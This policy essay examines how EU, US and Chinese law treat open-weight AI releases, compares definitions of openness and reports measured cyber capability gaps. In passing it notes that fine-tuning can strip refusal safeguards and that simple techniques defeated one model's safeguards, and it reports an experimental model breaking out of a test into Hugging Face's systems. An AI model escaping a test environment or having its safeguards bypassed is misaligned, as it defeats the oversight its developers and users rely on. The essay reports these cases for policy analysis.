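# How national rules on open-weight AI models connect with international agreements on AI risk

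## What an open-weight release is and why it crosses borders

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run it. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China release their best-known models this way, as does Mistral in France. OpenAI and Amazon in the United States have released some of theirs this way too. Governments regulate these releases differently, and international agreements on AI risk rarely include anything specific about them. This matters because a published model is a file that people in every country can download from a public website, whichever country's law governed its publication.

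### What a download contains

A large language model consists mostly of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats the weights as the part that matters most for regulation. Producing them takes enormous resources, and whoever holds them can put the model to new uses without spending those resources again. Developers who publish the weights often keep the training data and code private.

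Many people use AI as a hosted model, which they can reach only through its operator's servers. The operator can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban a user, change the model or switch it off. A government can order the operator to do any of these things, and a single order can affect every user. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive required the American company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. To be sure of complying, Anthropic suspended the models for every customer.

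Users who download a model instead run the weights on machines of their choosing, offline if they like, and send no data back to the developer. They can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on new examples so that the weights change. A hospital might do this to adapt a general model to medical notes, but others can use it to remove safeguards. A model learns to refuse harmful requests through training, and this behavior is stored in its weights, so further training can often reverse it easily. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change. The filters, monitoring and account bans of a hosted model run on the operator's servers and do not come with the download.

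### From developer to user

Several parties, often in different countries, stand between the company that trains a model and the person who uses it, and a government has more power over some of them than others.

A state's authority is greatest over the developer, before the weights are published. It can require a developer on its territory to test a model, delay its release, or keep the weights private. Developers do some of this voluntarily. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold the weights back for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before releasing the weights, it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw),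 according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). It opened the model to users of its own servers on 24 October and published the weights on 4 November. For those eleven days Kimi K3.1 Pro was an ordinary hosted model, and Moonshot could still have decided to keep the weights private. After that, authority over Moonshot gave a state very little control over this model, though it still matters for the company's next one.

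The weights then go to a repository, a website that stores models for download. Hugging Face, the central one, held more than 200,000 text-generation models when Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025. A government with authority over Hugging Face could order it to delete a model. That would stop downloads from the site and deter casual users, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have their copies, and any of them could upload it elsewhere.

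Cloud hosts come next. These companies run published weights on their own servers and sell access. They matter a great deal for the largest models, which are far too big for an ordinary computer to load. Kimi K3, for example, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Even professional testers use hosts. Some results for Chinese open models in data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, come from versions run by the American companies Fireworks and Together. A host can monitor and ban users just as the operator of a closed model can, and the state where it does business can require it to, even if the developer is based elsewhere. OECD's *AI openness*, using data from spring 2025, lists the United States, China and France as the leading developers of open-weight models, but finds that hosts in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore offer the most of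 them. A Dutch regulator may therefore have more control over the daily use of some Chinese models than a Chinese regulator does, at least for customers who rent access instead of downloading the weights.

Anyone who has the weights can also make a derivative, a new model made by further training or other changes. A state can bind a company that sells a derivative in its market, but it has little chance of finding every hobbyist who alters a model and uploads the result under another name. Developers have similar trouble enforcing the licences they attach to their weights. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

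A state can still prosecute the user, since hacking is a crime whatever tool the hacker uses, but it cannot easily see a model running on a private machine. According to IISD's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by experts from many countries, misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

### Why one country's permission serves for all

Open weights, as Özcan and colleagues put it, have "no undo button". The reason is mundane. Copying a file costs almost nothing and leaves the original where it was, so a recall would need every holder in every jurisdiction to delete their copy, and nobody has a list of the holders. Updates don't help either, because a downloaded model changes only if its user wants it to. (For a business that depends on the model this is an attraction. It is the same property in both cases.)

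Suppose that thirty states forbid the publication of models above some level of danger, and that one other state, home to a leading developer, allows it. If that developer publishes such a model, a criminal in any of the thirty states can download it the same day. The prohibition would still keep local developers from publishing such models, and would probably keep local companies from offering or building on the foreign one, but it would not stop most of the people it was meant to stop.

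In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai could also build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques usually defeated its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, which is a reason to discount their view of Z.ai's safeguards somewhat. Their general picture is still plausible, since British government testers had earlier found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model barely hindered them. Anthropic's restricted release gave defenders only a few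 months' head start, because another company decided how to release the next such model.

People draw opposite conclusions from this. Hall interviewed Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Stoica doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious actors elsewhere, and he also dislikes leaving the strongest systems to a few companies. Clark is more worried about the spread of open models. In *Import AI 465*, he argues that most AI policy assumes a small number of operators that a government can pressure, and that releases such as Kimi K3 invalidate that assumption. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which is one of those operators. Both arguments count against a purely national restriction. Whether they count against an international one depends on whether the states with capable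 developers would join it.

"Permission for all" does need a qualification. A right to download is not the means to run, and 2.8 terabytes of weights are useless to someone with a laptop. I would be wrong to lean on this for long, though,

 because an attacker can rent servers and because smaller models improve too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the frontier, meaning the best models of the day, within a year or less.

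### How far behind the open models are

A state's choice to permit open-weight releases matters to other countries only if its developers are near the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest suit an expert with ten years' experience. AISI then looked for a closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two release dates. The four-month estimate comes from GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, which performed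 about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February.

The seven-month figure comes from a different test, in which the model must carry out a 32-step attack by itself on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders and security alerts of a well-protected real one. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so the estimate may slightly understate their abilities. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

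Other estimates are similar. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but on overall ability it matched GLM-5.2 with an older model, GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places the later GLM-5.3 at the upper end of AISI's range. In December AISI reported that the gap had "broadly held" while the capability available to everyone had increased. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an open model from November performs about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed model from June. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per exploit.

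A restriction that covers only closed models can delay the spread of a capability by perhaps half a year. That helps defenders who need time to prepare, but it is much shorter than the years that treaties usually take.

Most of the leading open models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared general ability on 3 December 2026 and found Kimi K3.1 Pro in front, at a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts from public releases, and companies may have had equally good models in private before then. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were also Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall. For now, then, the release decisions with the widest effect abroad are mostly Chinese.

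### What openness is good for

The claimed benefits of open release are substantial, and some are hard to get any other way, which makes it harder for states to agree to stop it. AISI mentions privacy, low cost, adaptation to particular tasks, and safety research that needs access to the weights. The OECD article adds competition, training for students and researchers, and versions for less common regions and cultures. Open weights also offer independence. After June 2026, a foreign company that had built its business on an American hosted model had an obvious reason to want a model that no government could switch off.

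Open-weight models can also help security. Hall reports that when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test that summer and got into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because safety restrictions on commercial American models had blocked analysis of some of the malicious code.

The monetary value of all this is less clear. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models as such and had to infer their value from research on open science and open-source software. The OECD article recommends asking about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already get from closed models or a search engine. This is sensible, but each country's releases lower the marginal risk of the next country's, and the article warns that a series of ever more permissive baselines can slowly raise the tolerance for harm.

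### Four forms of connection

Only the developer's own state can reliably stop a release, and only before it happens. Other states have to work through that state, and they could do so in four ways. States could adopt common definitions, using the same terms and thresholds to decide which models and releases their rules cover. They could share information about planned releases, test results and incidents. They could agree to mutual recognition, with each state accepting the other's test results, certificates or rules in place of its own. Finally, two or more states could agree on limits, committing that no developer under their authority will publish a model above a stated level of danger.

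## Which models count as open

States that want common definitions have to start by defining "open". Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3, and Moonshot calls it an open-weight model, as most people would. Yet K3 does not meet the best-known definition of open-source AI or a proposed definition of "open weight", and it almost certainly fails the EU's legal test too. All three tests depend on what the licence lets people do with the weights.

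### Four definitions

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that approves open-source software licences, has a separate definition for AI. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, without asking permission. Weights reveal little about how a model was made, so the developer must also publish all the code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, but they must describe it and disclose its source. The licence may require people to release modified versions on the same terms. The definition has no legal force, and few models meet it. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), an open-source group, list the research models OLMo and Pythia as meeting the definition, and Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral as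 failing to meet it.

The Open Weight Definition is for developers who keep their training data private. The Open Source Alliance announced it at the 2025 AI summit in Paris. Its announcement, *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI “Open Washing”* (2025), says a model qualifies if anyone may download, use and distribute it, even commercially, without restrictions, approval or licence fees. "Open washing" means calling a model open source while withholding what people would need to rebuild it. This definition has no legal force either, and OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* is a draft numbered 0.1. It is also narrower than ordinary usage. The cloud company Hivenet points out that people call models open-weight whether their terms are very permissive or very restrictive.

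The EU's test has legal consequences because the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, exempts some open releases of general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) from some of its duties. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the Act does not define "open source". To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, all under a "free and open-source licence". The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, explained how it interprets these terms in guidelines that July. The information about use must cover at least the model's capabilities and limitations, the kinds of input and output it handles, and whatever another company needs to build it into a product. The Act does not require developers to publish training data or training code, so a model can pass the EU's test and fail OSI's. inno3, a French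 consultancy, calls the EU's test minimalist because it does not ensure that anyone could replicate the model.

The licence must let anyone obtain the model for free, use it, modify it and pass it on. It may require users to credit the developer and to keep the same terms when they redistribute. The Commission's examples of disqualifying restrictions are:

- limits to research or non-commercial use
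- bans on redistribution
- restrictions that begin above a certain number of users
- separate commercial licences for particular uses

A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model, and the Commission interprets "charge" broadly. A developer doesn't qualify if it gives the model to academics for free but bills businesses, or if users must buy support to get access. Collecting personal data counts as a charge unless the data are used only for the model's security. Developers can sell optional extras without losing the exemption.

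A developer whose model passes the test is exempt from some documentation duties and, if based outside the EU, does not have to appoint an EU representative. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still lists the exemption after the EU amended the Act in July. Systemic-risk models, the Act's category for the most capable ones, get no exemption, however permissive their licence. The EU's definition of openness therefore makes the least difference for the models that most worry other governments. The definition is also provisional because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges.

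The newest definitions come from the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), whose digital ministers approved a text on AI openness in Paris on 29 May 2026. The text sets out four labels, all for models whose developers release, free of charge, the weights and the code needed to run them (G7, 2026).

| G7 label | Training code | Training data | Licence |
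|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Required | Required in full | Open-source |
| Open Source AI | Required | Required, unless sharing is legally or technically impossible | Open-source |
| Open Weights AI | Not required | Not required | Open-source |
| Weights Available AI | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for example by purpose, region or commercial status |

The G7 defines an open-source licence as one that permits use, inspection, modification and redistribution without restrictions. Staff from the Open Source Initiative (OSI) spent three months helping to draft the text. According to OSI (2026), the text allows fewer excuses for withholding training data than OSI's own definition does. The ministers encourage G7 members to adopt the labels, but they call the document a "non-binding reference". It doesn't change national or international rules, and the labels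 create no duties or exemptions.

### Hard cases

A model like OLMo, whose developer publishes nearly everything, counts as open under all of these definitions. The next table applies them to releases that are harder to classify. Its classifications are inferences from the texts, since no court or regulator has ruled on these cases.

| Release | OSI | Open Weight Definition | EU test | G7 label |
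|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, custom commercial licence | No | No | Almost certainly not | Weights Available |
| FLUX.1 [dev], non-commercial licence | No | No | No | Weights Available |
| Weights for selected users only, before general publication | No | No | Probably not | Unclear |
| Licence that excludes residents of one region | No | No | Almost certainly not | Weights Available |
| Licence that forbids only dangerous uses | No | No | Yes, if proportionate | Weights Available |
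| Derivative of Kimi K3 | No | No | Almost certainly not | Weights Available |

Kimi K3's licence, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page reproduces in full, lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the model. The main exception is for companies that sell access to language models in a way that gives customers real control over the inputs or the training. Such a company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over any twelve months. A second clause requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Purely internal use is exempt from both requirements.

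An ordinary business can therefore build K3 into its product without asking permission, and the restriction falls almost entirely on cloud hosts. The blog Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" and reports that almost all platforms that resell models already exceed it. The restriction fails the EU's test, which rules out separate commercial licences for particular uses. It also gives Moonshot some say over who hosts K3. A developer could in principle make safety measures a condition of such a licence, though K3's public licence doesn't require any.

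The previous model, Kimi K2, is harder to classify. Willison (2026) compares the two licences in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* and finds that K2's added only the display clause to the MIT licence, a short and very permissive standard text. The Commission allows developers to require credit but not to impose restrictions that start at a certain number of users, and K2's clause arguably does both.

Models licensed only for non-commercial use are easy to classify, but they show how loosely companies use terms like "open". Black Forest Labs describes its image model FLUX.1 [dev] as having "open weights" but bars commercial use without further permission, according to Hivenet. Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, reports a similar ban in MiniMax M2.7's licence, which is labelled "MIT-style". A research-only licence is also different from the AI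 Act's exclusion for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A company that sells commercial rights to the same model would struggle to claim that exclusion.

Staged releases are hard to classify because none of the four definitions has a rule about timing. The Commission allows developers to verify users for safety reasons, provided the checks do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. Giving the weights only to a few chosen partners goes well beyond verification, so the model would probably become open under the EU definition only when the weights were released to the public. If a partner leaked the weights before then, anyone could download them, but the model would still have no open licence.

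Deciding whether a model is open is harder when it has several versions. The European Commission treats everything one developer makes from the same large pre-training run (the main, most expensive stage of training) as a single model. If a company hosted a strong version and published a weaker one, the two would be one model under EU law, even though only the weaker one could be downloaded. The G7 text has no rule for this.

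A licence that excludes users in a particular region, as some of Meta's do with the EU, does not count as open because the Commission expects access for "anyone interested". A developer that excludes residents of Brazil therefore loses the EU exemption and keeps its EU duties, while one that clearly excludes the EU may avoid those duties. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider.

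A derivative's status depends partly on the original model. Moonshot's hosting and display clauses extend to derivatives of K3, so a fine-tuner cannot remove them by publishing the result under a freer licence. The MIT licence lets fine-tuners publish their results on any terms, including closed ones. Making a derivative more open on the G7's scale is harder. Even if a fine-tuner publishes all of its own data and code, the derivative cannot count as Open Source AI if the original developer kept its training code private. In the EU, most fine-tuners need no exemption, because the Commission gives them a provider's duties only when they change the model substantially.

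The EU and the G7 treat licences that forbid dangerous uses differently. The Commission's guidelines permit terms that bar uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and do not single out groups unfairly. This is hard to reconcile with another passage of the guidelines, which permits no restrictions on use beyond credit and redistribution terms. OSI requires freedom to use a model for any purpose, so a model with such a clause does not meet its definition, and the G7 moves the model down to Weights Available. A developer that adds a ban on building weapons can therefore keep its EU exemption but lose the better G7 label. It is strange for governments concerned about misuse to give a model a lower label because of such a ban, even if the ban may do little against a determined criminal.

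### Whether the words must come first

OSI's director, Duane O'Brien, told the G7 ministers that open source transformed the software industry only because the people working together agreed on what the term meant. The Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* reports that AI developers face a proliferation of incompatible custom licences because "open" has no consistent definition.

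A shared definition matters even more in agreements between states. Suppose two governments promise to warn each other before any "open-weight release", but one follows ordinary usage and the other follows the G7 label. When a company under the second government's authority prepares to release a model with a licence like K3's, that government sends no warning because it classifies the model as only Weights Available. The first government thinks the promise has been broken, though both acted in good faith. They could have avoided the dispute by agreeing on one definition beforehand.

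The objection to a shared term is that it can hide different legal effects. In the EU, "open source" reduces a developer's duties, while in the G7 text it is only a description. Even within the AI Act, the term is used in several ways. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* counts four provisions with exemptions for open source, one of which covers AI systems instead of models. Two governments could sign a statement in support of "open-source AI" with quite different ideas of what they had agreed to exempt. The shared term might even make such a misunderstanding more likely, because neither government would think to ask about the difference.

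This objection is a good one against agreeing only on a label. It has less force against agreeing on the underlying facts, such as whether the public can download the weights, since when, and on what terms. Governments can share those facts and still attach their own legal consequences to them. Not every agreement has to wait for a general vocabulary either, since the drafters of a treaty can define "release" for that treaty alone. They need a shared definition only by the time a commitment takes effect.

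### What the G7 wording settles

The G7 text gives governments a way to distinguish K3 from a model under a standard open-source licence, and it discourages them from calling either open source when the training code is missing. That is useful to buyers and to officials who write procurement rules. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, applied the G7's labels to 40 downloadable models. Half were Open Weights, half were Weights Available, and none qualified as Open Source AI. RedMonk concludes that the G7 has in effect retired "open source" as a term for competitive models, but doubts that the G7 can make the industry adopt the new labels.

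China poses a particular difficulty because it is not a G7 member and its companies publish most of the leading open models. Moonshot released K3 two months after the Paris meeting and called it "open weight", although it does not qualify as open weight under the G7's labels. The G7 text changes little inside the G7 either, since France, Germany and Italy must still apply the AI Act's test regardless of a model's label.

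The most important distinction among the G7 labels, between Open Weights and Weights Available, is poorly suited to agreements about risk because it depends on a model's licence, which will not deter someone planning a cyberattack. A commitment that covered only "Open Weights AI" would miss half of RedMonk's 40 models, and a developer could exclude any new release by adding a revenue clause to its licence. An agreement on dangerous releases would have to cover all four G7 labels, as well as models whose weights are leaked or sold, which fit none of the labels.

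## What the law takes a release to be in the EU, the United States and China

Suppose a developer is about to upload the weights of a newly trained large model, Heron, to Hugging Face under the MIT licence. Heron exceeds every size threshold in the laws discussed below, and it can find security flaws and write working exploits. EU law would treat the upload as placing a product on the market, US law as publishing information, and Chinese law as exporting technology. The classification determines which officials have a say, and whether they have it before the upload, when it could still make a difference.

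### Placing a model on the EU market

Much like the EU's laws on toys or machinery, the AI Act puts duties on the "provider", usually the developer, who places a general-purpose model on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider can do this by uploading the model to a public repository, or by offering it through an API, which lets other programs send requests to a hosted model. The Act therefore applies to Heron whether the developer publishes the weights or keeps them and sells access.

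Every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption for open models removes the first two, but Heron is a systemic-risk model and does not qualify. Its developer has all four duties and, if it is based outside the EU, needs a representative there. It must also:

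- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks the model could create in the EU
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office
- protect the model and the machines it is stored on against attack

A developer that places a model on the EU market has the same obligations wherever it is based. They apply to a company in Hangzhou with no European office just as they apply to Mistral in Paris.

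A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Developers budget training compute in advance, so the notice can be due before the model is finished. The Act's preamble describes the notice as especially valuable for models that developers plan to release openly, because the rules may be harder to enforce after release.

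The Commission does not license releases, however. Heron's developer can send its notice, run its tests and then upload the weights whenever it chooses. Only its duty to reduce systemic risk might prevent this. The developer cannot meet that duty with an operator's filters and account bans, or with refusals that others can train away. It could weaken the model's hacking ability before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If that is not enough, it can reduce the risk only by keeping the weights private. The Act does not say this explicitly, but companies that sign the EU's code of practice, which is one way to show that they comply, promise to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The developer makes that judgment itself, at least at first.

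The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

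Some of these powers are much more useful than others against an open-weight model. Evaluation is easier than with a closed model, because the Commission can download the weights like anyone else. An order to withdraw Heron would not affect copies already downloaded. A fine would worry a company that sells other services in Europe, but the Commission might struggle to collect one from a start-up with no assets there. The best time for the Commission to act would be between the early notice and the upload. How much it could do then is less clear, because the provider's obligations depend on placing the model on the market, which the provider would not yet have done.

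### Publishing information in the United States

The United States has no federal statute on releasing AI models. The closest federal equivalent is export law, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Export law covers technology as well as physical goods, so a company can export technology by emailing a file abroad or by showing it to a foreign national in a US office. BIS can require a licence for these transfers, depending on the technology, the destination and the recipient.

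But the public-domain exclusion puts "published" information outside these regulations. Technology or software counts as published once the public can get it and is free to pass it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. Heron's developer can therefore end the government's authority over the weights by publishing them. While the weights are on a private server, the developer may need a licence to send them to a military laboratory in a rival country, but it needs no licence to upload them for the whole world, including that laboratory.

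The exclusion is defensible because licensing the export of something that anyone can read in a library achieves nothing, and requiring permission to publish looks like censorship. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the government's licensing rules for encryption source code violated the right to free speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government had loosened the rules. No court has decided whether model weights are speech. The argument seems weaker for weights than for source code, since no human reads weights to learn anything, but a government that tried to license their publication would certainly have to argue the point.

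The exclusion also has exceptions, which suggests that BIS could write one for dangerous models. People who publish source code for some non-standard kinds of encryption must notify the government. Since 2020, certain computer files for making guns have remained under export control even when someone posts them online. The gun files are the closer precedent because officials decided they were too dangerous for the ordinary rule.

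The licence also affects whether weights count as "published". Heron's MIT licence does not restrict redistribution of the weights. Weights posted under a licence that forbids redistribution are much less certain to count.

BIS has written one rule specifically about weights, and that rule left the exclusion unchanged. The diffusion rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, dealt mainly with advanced chips. It also required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies. It did not cover open-weight models, because officials judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so every strong open release would have freed some closed models from control. In May 2025, two days before most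 companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

In June 2026 the government restricted hosted models instead, with an order that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for every customer. BIS had advised for years that a company that lets foreigners use software on its servers is providing a service, not exporting the software, but the June order applied to people who received no copy of the models. The Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center's *Weekly Report on Trade Measures and Legal Services* (2026) listed the order on 22 June as a Commerce Department ban on foreign use of two AI models. Its 6 July issue listed the revocation, so the ban was in force for at most 24 days. Even if the order had stayed in force, the government could not have used it against Heron after publication.

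In August 2026 the US federal government introduced a voluntary review of frontier models before their release, but it excludes open-weight models. If the review is meant to catch problems while they can still be fixed, open-weight models need it more, because a developer can change a hosted model after release but not an open-weight one such as Heron. The strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to volunteer. CAISI can test these models once they are public, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then it is too late to keep the weights private if officials discover a danger.

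State law fills some of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models and has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so Heron's upload counts as deployment. By the day of the upload, the developer must publish a report on the model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A large developer must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks in the model report and publish a general framework explaining how it handles them. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let California delay or forbid the upload.

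New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition would have been the closest thing in American law to a power to stop Heron, but the governor and legislators dropped it from the final version. Other governments should be careful about relying on either law, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

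### Exporting technology from China

China regulates the upload as a technology export. Since 2001 its government has kept a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. China's Ministry of Commerce (2025) explained when it last revised the catalogue that companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence for restricted ones. They can export other technologies freely but must register the contract. The catalogue is largely about industry. In that revision, for example, the ministry removed traditional Chinese building techniques and added methods for making battery cathodes.

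On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). It proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments on the draft until 15 November. It also required companies to register exports of the same technologies before making them. This requirement took effect at once and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. As far as is publicly known, the ministries had not issued a final catalogue by early December, so a Chinese developer that published Heron then would have had to register but would not yet have needed a licence.

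#### What the draft would control

According to Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026), a post from a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, the draft would prohibit the export of AI models of any size trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". Both are official categories of sensitive data. The draft would also restrict models that exceed numerical limits on size or capability, as Heron does. It would restrict AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, above a certain level of performance and prohibit those used mainly in defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

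Other entries concern hacking. In CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson listed AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code among the prohibited items. AI-assisted technology for discovering vulnerabilities would only be restricted.

According to the spokesperson, an export occurs when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model such as Heron on servers abroad is therefore an export. Using a Chinese model from abroad through an app or an API is not an export, because the customer receives only the model's answers.

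| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers access through an API, app or website | Outside export control |
| Offers a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Outside export control |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
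| Does any of these with technology that is already public | Outside export control |

An automatic licence is close to a formality, and the spokesperson described it with a phrase that means roughly "file and export". According to Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Export of 40 Technologies in AI, Biomedicine and Photovoltaics* (2026), models that are already open stay outside the rules, while developers of new ones can use the automatic licence. The Chinese public-domain exclusion therefore differs from the American one. Publishing Heron in the United States takes it out of export law, whereas publishing it in China is still an export, and only afterwards do the weights become public technology, which the ministry does not control.

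*No Running Away Now, China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026) applies the draft to real models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 exceed its size limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is smaller but still counts as restricted because it ranks among the world's ten most capable models. Rong concludes that the rules would hardly affect the published versions of K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because anyone can already download them. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so its developer could not rely on the exclusion to transfer the weights abroad.

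A Chinese company could therefore release its model to the whole world under an automatic licence, but would need an ordinary licence to install the same model, unpublished, for a single foreign bank. The American diffusion rule also treated open release more leniently than private transfer. This makes little sense as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from foreigners, but more sense if officials think open release brings benefits that private transfer does not. The ministry's spokesperson did say that the automatic licence was meant to support open-source innovation.

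Heron's ability to write exploits could change the answer. The automatic licence can apply only to restricted technology, since companies may not export prohibited technology at all. If "AI-driven malicious code generation" includes general-purpose models that can write malicious code, the ban would cover the release of China's most capable open models. If it includes only tools built for that purpose, the ban would not apply to the general models that foreign governments worry about most. The ministry's answers do not make clear which reading is correct. The promise of easier licences for open-source AI suggests the narrower one, because the broader one would leave the leading developers with little to publish.

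#### The registration duty already in force

The interim duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The duty also covers exports they had begun but not finished by 16 October.

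These rules are hard to apply to an upload. The MIT licence gives everyone permission to use Heron, including people abroad, so publishing the weights looks like licensing a technology for use abroad. But to register, a developer must state the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected value of the export. It can do this for a contract with one foreign buyer, but when it uploads weights it doesn't know who the recipients will be, and the price is zero.

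Yuyuan Tantian reported in a post on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had gone through registration and had completed both open-sourcing and licensing for use abroad. English-language reports made this sound like an approval. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) quotes a translation in which the companies obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese text doesn't say that anyone granted them rights, and the announcement describes a filing, with no mention of a power to refuse registration. The post does not identify the models, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. If the post is accurate, the procedure took less than a week and did not prevent the releases.

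Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a more informative case, because Moonshot published its weights 19 days after the registration duty began. If it is as large as K3, the duty should have applied. Either way, the new rules did not stop Moonshot from releasing one of the year's strongest open models.

#### How firmly China means to use the power

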